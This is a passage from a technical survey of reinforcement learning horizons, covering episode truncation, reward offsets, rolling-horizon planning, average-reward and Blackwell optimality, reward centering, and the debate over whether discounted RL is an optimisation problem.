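Pardo and colleagues tested both giving the agent a clock, for when the deadline is real, and bootstrapping at the cut-off, for when it isn't. They used a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gave a reward of -1, and each run lasted at most three steps. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. With a clock, the agent stayed put when both goals were out of reach. With bootstrapping at the cut-off, it learned the best policy for unlimited time, which was to head for the more valuable goal.

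They then trained PPO, a common deep RL algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input. Adding this input improved performance and stability on many of the tasks. At γ = 0.99, agents without it often kept pace at first and then levelled off, because better agents reach the time limit more often. At γ = 1, they often failed badly. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and for staying upright, the agent given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, in a "photo finish". At γ = 1, an agent without this input learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

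The dive is a good policy for a fixed-length run but a bad one for a robot that has to keep going. With bootstrapping at the time limit instead, an agent trained on episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The same change helped with experience replay, in which the algorithm relearns from stored steps. On one grid task, performance had deteriorated quickly as the number of stored steps grew, and bootstrapping at the limit almost eliminated this deterioration.

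Agents that can't observe the remaining time often still do reasonably well. This can happen because the limit is so long that the agent rarely reaches it, the observations contain clues about the time, or γ is low enough that not knowing the time has little effect. Bootstrapping relies on a good value estimate for the state where the episode was cut off, and short episodes from a fixed start may never take the agent far enough to learn one.

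### What libraries do now

Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, used a single "done" signal for every kind of ending, and many programmers treated every ending as a termination. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the difference correctly. (DQN is a deep version of Q-learning.) Gym 0.26 replaced the signal with two, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium keeps both.

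It is now common to handle episode endings correctly, using a value of zero after a termination and an estimated value after a truncation. Stable Baselines3's *RL Algorithms* documents this as the default for its off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "standard off-policy practice". *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for RL training, does the same. The user still has to label the ending correctly. In a forum thread, *Migrating from StableBaselines3, not able to reproduce results*, a user reports that marking a step limit as "terminated" made the value function collapse in two libraries.

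Another remedy is to let runs continue past the nominal limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the fact that, after $n$ extra steps, the ignored rewards are worth at most $r_{\max}\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. Each extra step multiplies this bound by $\gamma$.

A convenience limit can also affect how much the agent learns from its experience. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studied tasks in which the agent must reach a goal as fast as possible. The time limit strongly affected how often an untrained agent reached the goal within 20,000 steps, and agents that reached it more often before training ended up performing better. The paper therefore recommends tuning the limit like any other training setting. That is reasonable when the limit only resets a simulator, but not when it is a deadline that customers care about.

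### Adding a constant to every reward

Whether runs end also determines whether the zero point of the reward scale matters. Suppose a designer adds a constant $c$ to every reward in a continuing discounted task. For any policy and any starting state,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (r_t + c) \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;+\; \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

Every value rises by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. It also stays the same when every run has the same fixed length. If a run can end after a variable number of steps $L$, the added amount is $c(1-\gamma^L)/(1-\gamma)$, or $cL$ without discounting, and it depends on what the agent does. The table shows two undiscounted tasks in which a constant reverses the ranking:

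| Behaviour | Steps | Original return | Constant added per step | New return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route to a goal, −1 per step | 5 | −5 | +2 | 5 |
| Detour to the same goal | 9 | −9 | +2 | 9 |
| Robot stays upright, +1 per step | 100 | 100 | −2 | −100 |
| Robot falls over at once | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Adding a positive constant $c$ to the reward at each step before the episode ends encourages the agent to prolong the episode, while a negative $c$ encourages it to finish early. This can reverse the ranking of policies because the reward after a true end stays at zero. In a discounted task, adding $c$ to the steps after the end too would restore the original ranking.

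Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy when the policy affects how long an episode lasts. This causes trouble when a program learns the reward function from people's choices between pairs of short clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines the usual assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Under that assumption, if the clips are equally long, the constant adds the same amount to both totals, so the program can't infer it from the choices. The learned reward could be −1 per step or +1 per step, and at +1 the best policy avoids the goal because reaching it ends the episode.

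*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) documents both kinds of failure in adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from an expert, and the agent earns reward for actions that look like the expert's. One common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative. Suppose the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent that returns to state 1 once before finishing collects the first reward twice. With γ = 0.99 and the classifier outputs in the paper's example, the direct route returns 1.78 and the detour 2.44. In experiments with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly, an agent trained on this reward completely failed to reproduce the expert's behaviour, despite 600 demonstrations.

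Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained with a different variant of the method commonly learned to end the episode early to avoid further penalties. At the start of training, the classifier can easily tell the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative. The researchers address this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends instead of setting it to zero.

They also ran a test on Hopper with an untrained classifier that output 0.5 for everything, so every step earned the same positive reward. Because a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, the agent could earn more by staying upright, and it still reached about a third of the expert's score. A researcher could easily mistake that score for successful imitation. For this reason, the developers of imitation, a library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, recommend testing such methods only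 on episodes of fixed length. For several algorithms, the library stops with an error by default if episode lengths vary.

In a continuing task, adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it much harder to learn. At γ = 0.99, adding 100 raises every value by 10,000, and the network has to learn this offset along with the much smaller differences between actions. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), this shift caused nearly every tested combination of algorithm and task to fail. Naik and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward, which removes any constant.

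### Planning a fixed number of steps ahead, for ever

An agent with a rolling horizon never gets closer to the end of it, because the agent plans $N$ steps ahead, takes the first action, and then plans $N$ steps ahead again. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) distinguishes this from an episode of $N$ steps. In one of its examples, the best policy for an episode is to stay until the last step and then go. A rolling-horizon agent that makes the same plan always has $N$ steps left, so it would never go.

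Such an agent can put off a worthwhile task for ever. Suppose the taxi earns 1 per step in town and can go in for an upgrade once. The manufacturer pays 3 on the step when the taxi arrives, the workshop then keeps it for nine steps without earnings, and afterwards it earns 2 per step for good. With a five-step window and no discounting, the possible plans are worth:

| Plan | Reward within the window |
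|---|---|
| Upgrade on step 1 | 3 |
| Upgrade on step 3 | 5 |
| Upgrade on step 5 | 7 |
| No upgrade | 5 |

The best plan is to work for four steps and go in for the upgrade on the fifth. After one step of work, the taxi plans again, and the best plan is again to work for four steps first. It therefore earns 1 per step forever and never gets the upgrade, although every plan includes it. If the taxi actually stopped after five steps, it would carry out the plan and collect the 7.

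A longer window helps once it covers enough of the benefit. Over $N \ge 10$ steps, upgrading at once earns $2N - 17$ and upgrading on the last step earns $N + 2$, so the taxi upgrades immediately only if it plans at least 20 steps ahead. The designer can also keep the short window and add an estimate of the final state's value, as a learning algorithm should do at a truncation. At γ = 0.99, an upgraded taxi is worth 200. Starting the upgrade now is worth $3 + \gamma^{10} \times 200 \approx 183.9$, while waiting one step first is worth about 183.0. With accurate values for the final state, the taxi would therefore upgrade immediately even if it planned only one step ahead.

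## Average reward and the limit as the discount factor approaches one

In a continuing task, a designer who has no reason to favor a particular discount factor or horizon can rank policies by their long-run average reward per step. This average-reward criterion gives no weight to rewards and losses that occur only finitely many times.

### Gain and bias

A policy's average reward, also called its gain and written $g^\pi(s)$, is the expected reward per step for a run that starts in $s$, in the limit as the run's length goes to infinity.

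The bias is the total surplus or shortfall, compared with earning the gain at every step from the start:

$$h^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (r_t - g^\pi) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

The taxi's Airport policy has a gain of 2. From the airport it averages 2 right away, so its bias there is 0. From town it earns 0 instead of 2 on the first step, so its bias there is −2. (If rewards repeat in a fixed cycle, as in the two-loop MDP, this sum never settles, and the bias is the long-run average of the partial sums.)

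When the best gain $g^*$ is the same from every state, it satisfies the average-reward Bellman equation, together with a bias function $h^*$:

$$g^* + h^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, h^*(s') \Big].$$

On the right, $R(s,a)$ is the reward for the next step, and the sum is the expected bias of the state that follows. On the left, $h^*(s)$ is the bias of the current state and $g^*$ is the average reward per step. For the best action, the reward plus the expected change in bias equals $g^*$. In town, driving scores 0 + 0 = 0, which matches the left side, 2 − 2 = 0. Working scores only 1 − 2 = −1, so the taxi should drive. Adding the same constant to every $h^*(s)$ leaves the equation true, so the equation determines only the differences in bias between states.

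### When the starting state matters

The best gain is the same from every state if the MDP is weakly communicating. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (Jiao, Woo and colleagues, 2026) defines this as having a set of states within which some policy leads from any state to any other, while the agent eventually leaves all other states for good, whatever it does. The taxi example meets this condition because the taxi can drive both ways.

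Many results need stronger conditions. An MDP is unichain if every policy ends up in a single group of recurring states, wherever it starts. It is ergodic if every policy keeps returning to every state, without following a fixed cycle. The taxi's MDP is neither, because a taxi that always works where it stands never leaves its starting place. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that checking whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard, even when the whole MDP is known.

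They also note that the gain can jump when the policy changes only slightly, which can make gradient-based learning inefficient. Suppose the taxi always works when it is at the airport, and when it is in town, drives to the airport with probability $p$ at each step. Its gain is 2 for any $p$ above zero, because it eventually reaches the airport, but at $p = 0$ its gain from town is 1.

The single Bellman equation can fail if the agent can enter a state it can never leave. Suppose the taxi can sign a contract that pays a bonus of 10 and keeps it in town forever, earning 1 per step. In the state after signing, the equation is $g^* + h^* = 1 + h^*$, so $g^*$ would have to be 1. At the airport, the option to work requires $g^*$ to be at least 2. No single number satisfies both, so each state needs its own best gain. The agent must first keep only the actions that preserve the highest gain it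 can still reach, then compare their biases. Learning by trial and error is also difficult here, because a taxi that signs the contract to find out what it pays can't go back.

### Losses that the average ignores

Suppose one policy earns 1 per step. Another loses 1,000 once, at the start, and earns 1.001 per step. The second has the higher gain, so it wins under average reward. With discounting, the extra 0.001 per step is worth $0.001/(1-\gamma)$:

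| γ | Value of the extra 0.001 per step | Value after subtracting the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −999.9 |
| 0.9999 | 10 | −990 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.9999999 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

The second policy is better only when γ exceeds 0.999999, which corresponds to an effective horizon of a million steps. That is about 12 days at one decision per second, or more than 2,700 years at one decision per day. Under average reward, neither the length of the wait nor the size of the loss matters, so the ranking would be the same if the policy lost a billion. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, a 2024 paper on control, calls gain-optimal policies "arguably not highly suitable in practice" and describes bias optimality as a stricter alternative.

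Average reward gives no weight to a finite one-time penalty, which matters when the harm is irreversible. For example, a dredging robot could work slightly faster by destroying a reef, and its designer could set a penalty of 1,000 for doing so. A robot that maximizes average reward would destroy the reef for any permanent increase in output, even if the penalty were a million. The designer has to forbid the action or make the penalty permanent. The state could record that the reef is gone, with a penalty of 0.002 on every later step. If the extra output is worth 0.001 per step, the robot then leaves the reef alone. With discounting, the designer could use either a single penalty or a permanent one, because a single penalty $C$ is equivalent to a penalty of $C(1-\gamma)$ on that step and every later one.

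Average reward is just as extreme in the other direction. Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-billion chance at each step of permanently shutting the robot down, after which it earns no reward. The shutdown will happen eventually, so the policy's gain is 0, and it ranks below a safe policy that earns 0.001 per step. If every policy carries such a risk, as with the machine that eventually breaks down beyond repair, all have a gain of 0 and the criterion can't rank them.

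### Blackwell optimality

We can see how average reward relates to discounting by splitting the discounted value into three parts:

$$V_\gamma^\pi(s) = \frac{g^\pi(s)}{1-\gamma} + h^\pi(s) + e_\gamma^\pi(s).$$

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that the last term vanishes as γ approaches 1. For the Airport policy starting in town, it is exactly zero, since $2\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 2/(1-\gamma) - 2$. When γ is close to 1, the first term outweighs the others, so the policy with the higher gain has the higher value. If two policies have the same gain, the one with the higher bias has the higher value.

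Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, studied the undiscounted problem as the limit of discounted ones. He showed that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1, now called a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof:

1. For a fixed policy that ignores the time step, the value of each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
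2. The difference between two such values is also a ratio of polynomials. It is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ.
3. There are finitely many deterministic policies and states, so one of these crossing points is the largest, and it lies below 1.
4. Above it, no two policies change places, so a policy that is optimal there stays optimal all the way up.

By the same reasoning, the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes. The two-loop MDP has two segments, which meet at about 0.84. The argument relies on a finite MDP. Flynn shows in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming* that Blackwell's criterion can disagree with a closely related one when the MDP is not finite.

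Every Blackwell-optimal policy has the best possible gain, but not every policy with the best gain is Blackwell optimal. A policy that loses 1,000 for nothing, for example, can have the best gain but can't be Blackwell optimal. Blackwell optimality still does not protect the reef, because losing 1,000 once for an extra 0.001 per step is optimal at every γ above 0.999999 and is therefore Blackwell optimal.

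Between average reward and Blackwell optimality lies a series of increasingly strict criteria, which Veinott introduced in 1969. Each one breaks ties left by the one before:

| Level | What it compares | Better stream of rewards | Worse stream of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Gain | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 100, 0, 0, 0, … |
| 0 | Bias, if gains are equal | 2, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … |
| 1 | The next term, if biases are also equal | 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 0, … |

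*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) computes each further level by taking the bias again, with the negative of the previous bias as the reward. For the two streams in the last row this gives −1 and −2, so the stream with the earlier reward is preferred. A policy that is optimal at every level is Blackwell-optimal. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) proves that on the order of $\sqrt{n(1+\log W)}$ levels are enough for $n$ states and whole-number rewards of size up to $W$. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Blackwell optimality to language models, within a restricted set of policies.

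### The Blackwell discount factor

Blackwell's theorem doesn't specify how close to 1 the discount factor γ must be. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$, as the lowest value above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Anyone who knows this value, or an upper bound on it, can run an ordinary discounted algorithm at a higher γ and get a Blackwell-optimal policy.

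They distinguish this from the point above which one particular policy stays optimal. In their example, the agent chooses once among three actions:

| Action | Rewards | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, then 0 | $1$ |
| B | 0, 6, −8, then 0 | $6\gamma - 8\gamma^2$ |
| C | 0, 8/3, −16/9, then 0 | $\tfrac{8}{3}\gamma - \tfrac{16}{9}\gamma^2$ |

A is best below γ = 1/4, B is best from there to 1/2, and A is best again above 1/2, except that C ties with it at exactly 3/4. A is therefore Blackwell-optimal, but $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ is 3/4 rather than 1/2, because an algorithm run at 3/4 might return C. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that the better of two policies can switch any number of times, at any chosen discount factors. Getting the same policy at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 therefore doesn't prove that it is Blackwell-optimal.

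Their upper bound depends on the number of states $|S|$, the common denominator $m$ of the transition probabilities and rewards, and the largest reward numerator $r_\infty$:

$$\gamma_{\text{bw}} < 1 - \frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N}, \qquad N = 2|S|-1, \quad L = 2|S|\, r_\infty\, m^{2|S|}\, 4^{|S|}.$$

The proof treats each crossing point as a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1. A theorem about polynomials with integer coefficients then gives a minimum distance between the crossing point and 1.

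For the taxi, using its average rewards, $|S| = 2$, $m = 1$ and $r_\infty = 2$. The bound on $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ is about $1 - 5\times10^{-9}$, which gives an effective horizon of 200 million steps, while the true value is 0.5. With ten states, probabilities in tenths and rewards up to 1, the bound is about $1 - 10^{-553}$. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can't represent $10^{-553}$, so it rounds this bound to 1.

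The result is mainly of theoretical use. It was the first reduction from average reward to discounting that assumes nothing about how the states connect. The number of digits in the bound also grows slowly enough for exact linear programming to solve the problem in polynomial time. But the amount of experience that learning algorithms need typically grows with a power of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Allamigeon and colleagues get sharper bounds by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which reduces the degree of the polynomials from $2n-1$ to at most $n-1$. But they also construct examples in which the true threshold is very close to 1, which no improvement in the proof can change. In one example, stated in terms of rewards, the agent can do nothing and receive 0, or it can try to reach a state that gives 1 per step forever. With ten states, each attempt can give a reward of −3 and require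 nine successes in a row, each with probability 1/10. The agent can keep trying until it succeeds, so trying is the best policy under average reward. With discounting, trying is better only when γ exceeds about 0.9999999997.

### Coming close to the best average

A designer who can accept a slightly lower gain doesn't need to reach $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$. *Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards* (Kakade, 2001) bounds the average reward of the policy found by solving the discounted problem. The bound depends on how the effective horizon set by $\gamma$ compares with the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps the process takes to settle into its stationary distribution. If the effective horizon is much longer than the mixing time, most of the discounted return comes from steps after the process has settled. The paper extends the analysis to a policy-gradient method that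 uses a discount to estimate the gradient of the average reward, and shows that the estimate, though biased, is the exact gradient of a related discounted problem.

A simple bound of this kind uses the span of the bias, $\text{sp}(h^*)$, which is the difference between its highest and lowest values. If the best gain is the same from every state, and $g_\gamma$ is the gain of a policy that is optimal at γ, then

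$$g^* - g_\gamma \le (1-\gamma)\,\text{sp}(h^*).$$

This follows because a policy's discounted values, averaged over its stationary distribution, equal its gain divided by $1-\gamma$. The taxi's span is 2, so the loss in gain is at most $2(1-\gamma)$, which is less than 1 when γ exceeds one half. A deterministic taxi policy can only have a gain of 0, 1 or 2, so the bound guarantees that the taxi goes to the airport for any such γ. In a problem with a span of 50, γ = 0.998 is enough to come within 0.1 per step of the best gain. The policy that loses 1,000 once needs a γ so close to 1 because that one-time loss makes the span at least 1,000.

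### An average-reward algorithm

An agent can also learn to maximise average reward without a discount. The following version of Q-learning is the γ = 1 case of a method that Naik and colleagues describe in *Reward Centering*, using an idea that Wan, Naik and Sutton published in 2021. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state and a single estimate $\bar{g}$ of the gain. At each step it does the following:

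1. It picks an action $a$ in state $s$, usually the one with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.
2. It observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. It computes the error $\delta = r - \bar{g} + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$.
4. It adds $\alpha\delta$ to $Q(s,a)$ and $\eta\alpha\delta$ to $\bar{g}$, where $\alpha$ and $\eta$ set the step sizes.

Suppose all estimates start at 0, with α = 0.1 and η = 1. The taxi works at the airport and gets a fare of 4. The error is 4, so $Q(\text{airport}, \text{work})$ and $\bar{g}$ both rise to 0.4. On the next step no long fare turns up, so the error is 0 − 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.4, and both estimates drop to 0.36. Once the errors average zero for every action, $\bar{g}$ is 2. In town, the estimate for driving is then 1 higher than for working, so the taxi drives.

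If the agent instead estimated the gain with a running average of its rewards, it would measure the gain of its actual behaviour, including random actions, rather than that of the policy it is trying to learn about. Naik and colleagues demonstrate this on a row of seven states, where they evaluated a policy with an average reward of 0.25 using data from a policy that moved right, towards the larger reward, more often. The running average settled at around 0.5, while the estimate based on δ came much closer to 0.25.

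### Reward centering

Reward centering makes the same subtraction but keeps a discount factor below 1, so the error becomes $r - \bar{g} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$. It removes the term $g/(1-\gamma)$, which is the same for every state and so has no effect on which action is best. Naik and colleagues give an example with three states visited in a cycle, where leaving state A earns 3 and the other two steps earn nothing:

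| Values | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, γ = 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
| Standard, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Centered, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |
| Bias | 1 | −1 | 0 |

At γ = 0.99, a standard algorithm has to learn values of around 100 to detect differences of 1 or 2.

One test of reward centering used a queuing task in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs of different priority for a limited number of servers. Over 50 runs, standard Q-learning did worse when γ was close to 1. Q-learning with centering did not, and it matched or exceeded the standard method at each discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the learned values were about 268 without centering and 0.42 with it. At γ = 0.999, they were about 1,434 and 0.51. The tenfold longer horizon should have raised the uncentered values to nearly 2,700, which suggests that the standard agent was still learning the offset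 when training ended.

Results were similar on two simulated control tasks, moving a puck to changing targets and balancing a pendulum. In a game of catching falling fruit, the standard method with a linear value function already did well at high discount factors, and centering helped mainly after the researchers shifted all rewards by a constant. Centering doesn't carry over to episodic tasks, where subtracting a constant from every reward can change the best policy.

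Earlier theory also suggests that the large offset causes much of the difficulty near γ = 1. *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 2002) compares the two methods when the value estimate is a weighted sum of features. As γ approaches 1, the discounted estimate approaches the average-reward one. The methods also behave similarly during learning if the constant feature, which has the same value in every state, is scaled properly. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy suspected that poor scaling, rather than a fundamental difference between the methods, explained the computational advantage that some experiments had found for average-reward learning. Naik and colleagues respond that a constant feature cannot fully replace centering, because its weight interacts with all the other weights during learning.

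### Convergence and sample needs

Theory for average reward has lagged behind theory for discounting. A common shortcut is to take a guarantee for the discounted problem and let γ approach 1. Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, explain why this often fails. Error bounds for discounted policy-gradient methods can grow with the fifth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Converting a discounted total into an average multiplies the bound by only one factor of $1-\gamma$, so the bound still goes to infinity as γ approaches 1.

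Value iteration, which repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, converges faster than this reasoning suggests. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025) prove in *Revisiting Value Iteration* that its error shrinks geometrically even at γ = 1 if the optimal policy is unique and unichain. They measure the error by its span, which ignores any offset common to all states.

Arda and Eryilmaz study policy mirror descent, which shifts probability towards actions with better estimated values and is closely related to common policy-gradient methods. They prove that the gap to the best gain shrinks geometrically, down to a floor set by errors in the value estimates. For problems small enough for a table, with $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$, they reduce the number of samples needed from the order of $|S||A|\,t_{\text{mix}}^3$ to $|S|\,t_{\text{mix}}^3 +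 |S||A|\,t_{\text{mix}}^2$. With 100 states, 10 actions and a mixing time of 50, this is about one eighth as many samples, ignoring the other factors in the bounds. They also prove that no method can estimate the values with substantially fewer samples in the worst case.

Jiao and colleagues analyse a version of Q-learning that raises γ towards 1 on a schedule as it learns. It needs on the order of $|S||A|\,\text{sp}(h^*)^3/\varepsilon^3$ samples to estimate the best gain to within ε, so halving the error takes eight times the data. Their guarantee for finding a good policy is weaker, with fifth powers in place of the cubes. A more complicated algorithm by Lee and colleagues (2025) needs fewer samples, with squares in place of the cubes. Both algorithms require a simulator that can sample any action in any state on demand.

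None of these guarantees fully covers choices that permanently lower the best gain still available. Arda and Eryilmaz assume that every policy keeps returning to every state, and Jiao and colleagues assume a weakly communicating MDP, which rules out the taxi's contract. Arda and Eryilmaz cite work by Lee and Ryu that extends policy gradients to MDPs with several separate groups of recurring states. Their method searches for the best policy in a restricted class, and the number of samples it needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes 64 times the data instead of four.

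## The argument that discounted RL is not an optimisation problem

An optimisation problem needs a set of candidates and a function that gives each candidate a score. In RL, the candidates are the policies that the agent can represent. Average reward gives each policy one score if the long-run average doesn't depend on the starting state. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik et al., 2019) argues that discounted RL, as researchers usually define it, has no such function in continuing tasks.

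### The premises

The argument has five steps:

1. Under the usual definition, a policy $\pi^*$ is optimal at a given γ if $V_\gamma^{\pi^*}(s) \ge V_\gamma^{\pi}(s)$ for every state $s$ and every policy $\pi$.
2. This definition compares policies state by state, so it gives only a partial order. It doesn't rank the taxi's Town and Airport policies at γ = 0.4, for example.
3. With a full table of action probabilities, the partial order does no harm, because some policy has the highest value in every state at once. The agent can switch to a better action in one state without changing what it does anywhere else, and such a switch never lowers the value of any state.
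4. With function approximation, the agent usually can't represent that policy and has to settle for the best one it can represent. Often there is no such policy, because every representable policy is worth less than some other one in at least one state.
5. Large continuing tasks need function approximation, because they have too many states for a table and because the agent has to generalise between similar states.

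Naik and colleagues conclude that "best representable policy" has no definite meaning for discounted RL in continuing tasks, such as routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre. They see no such problem in episodic tasks, where the total reward over an episode is a natural score. But they say that tasks with extremely long episodes are "episodic in name only" and belong with the continuing ones.

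Steps 2 and 3 are mathematical facts, and step 5 is hard to dispute for an agent that works from camera images. The open questions are whether we have to accept the definition in step 1 and how often the conflict in step 4 occurs.

### Two states that look alike

Suppose an agent can't tell state A from state B. Action x gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and action y does the reverse. Whatever the agent does, the next state is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. An agent that could tell the states apart would choose x in A and y in B, and earn 1 at every step. This agent has to choose x with the same probability in both states.

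From the second step on, always choosing x earns 0.7 per step on average, and always choosing y earns 0.3. Only the first step depends on the starting state:

$$V^{x}(A) = 1 + \frac{0.7\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V^{x}(B) = \frac{0.7\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V^{y}(A) = \frac{0.3\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V^{y}(B) = 1 + \frac{0.3\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Always choosing x is better when starting from A at every γ, but always choosing y is better when starting from B if $1 > 0.4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which holds for γ below about 0.714.

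| Policy | From A, γ = 0.5 | From B, γ = 0.5 | From A, γ = 0.9 | From B, γ = 0.9 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 1.7 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| Always y | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| x in A, y in B (not representable) | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Below the threshold, the agent has no best policy in the sense of step 1, even if it can choose at random. Raising the probability of x always increases the value of state A and decreases the value of state B, so no probability is at least as good as every other in both states. Average reward, by contrast, ranks x first.

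At γ = 0.9 there is no conflict either, since always choosing x is best from both states. If A comes up with probability $q$, where $q$ is above one half, the threshold is $1/(2q)$. At $q = 0.505$ the policies therefore still conflict at the usual γ of 0.99, but the choice matters little because x averages 0.505 per step and y averages 0.495.

### Averaging over the states the agent visits

To rank all the policies, a designer has to reduce each policy's state values to one number, for example by taking a weighted average. An obvious choice is to weight each state by the share of time the agent spends there, which is the stationary distribution $d^\pi$. The ranking then doesn't depend on γ.

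To see why, write $R^\pi(s)$ for the expected reward in state $s$ under the policy and $P^\pi(s' \mid s)$ for the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. The value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Averaging both sides over $d^\pi$ gives

$$\sum_s d^\pi(s) V_\gamma^\pi(s) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) R^\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Big[\sum_s d^\pi(s) P^\pi(s' \mid s)\Big] V_\gamma^\pi(s').$$

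The first sum on the right is the average reward $g^\pi$. The bracket is the share of time spent in $s'$ one step later, which is $d^\pi(s')$ again, because a stationary distribution stays the same from one step to the next. The last sum is therefore γ times the left-hand side, and

$$\sum_s d^\pi(s) V_\gamma^\pi(s) = \frac{g^\pi}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the example at γ = 0.5, always choosing x scores 0.7 × 1.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.4, which is 0.7/(1 − 0.5). Always choosing y scores 0.6. Changing γ multiplies both scores by the same factor, so x still scores higher.

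Naik and colleagues point out that the result holds for any time weights with a finite sum, not only geometric ones, as long as the weights are the same in every state. If the agent starts in a state drawn from $d^\pi$, its expected reward is $g^\pi$ at every step, so the weights only multiply $g^\pi$ by their total. Hyperbolic discounting over an infinite run is an exception, because its weights add up to infinity.

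Anyone who scores policies by their discounted value, averaged over the states they actually visit, is therefore ranking them by average reward.

### Why Q-learning still depends on γ

An algorithm built on discounted values does not necessarily maximise average reward. In the two-loop MDP, Q-learning and Sarsa go left or right depending on γ. They pick the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, which isn't the same as maximising that value's average over all the states the agent visits.

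In the taxi example with γ = 0.4, Q-learning compares the policies from the taxi's current location. From town, staying is worth 1.67 and going to the airport is worth 1.33, so Q-learning learns to stay. The averaged score values each policy at the place where it spends its time in the long run, which gives 1.67 for the Town policy and 3.33 for the Airport policy, so the Airport policy scores higher.

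For a policy with adjustable parameters θ, the product rule separates the two effects of a small change:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_s d(s) V(s) = \underbrace{\sum_s d(s)\, \nabla_\theta V(s)}_{\text{values change}} + \underbrace{\sum_s V(s)\, \nabla_\theta d(s)}_{\text{visits change}}.$$

Q-learning improves the values and has nothing corresponding to the second sum. When actions don't affect later states, the second sum is zero and γ no longer matters. In the A/B example, Q-learning applied to what the agent can observe settles on x at every γ, because the two actions differ only in their average immediate rewards, 0.7 and 0.3.

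Naik and colleagues call greedy action selection a solution method rather than a problem definition. They leave open that an algorithm could estimate discounted values and then properly maximise their average over the visited states. In that case, γ would be a tuning parameter with no effect on the goal.

### The reply: choose the starting states

The argument has an obvious answer. Fix a distribution $\mu$ over starting states and score each policy by

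$$J_\gamma(\pi) = \sum_s \mu(s)\, V_\gamma^\pi(s).$$

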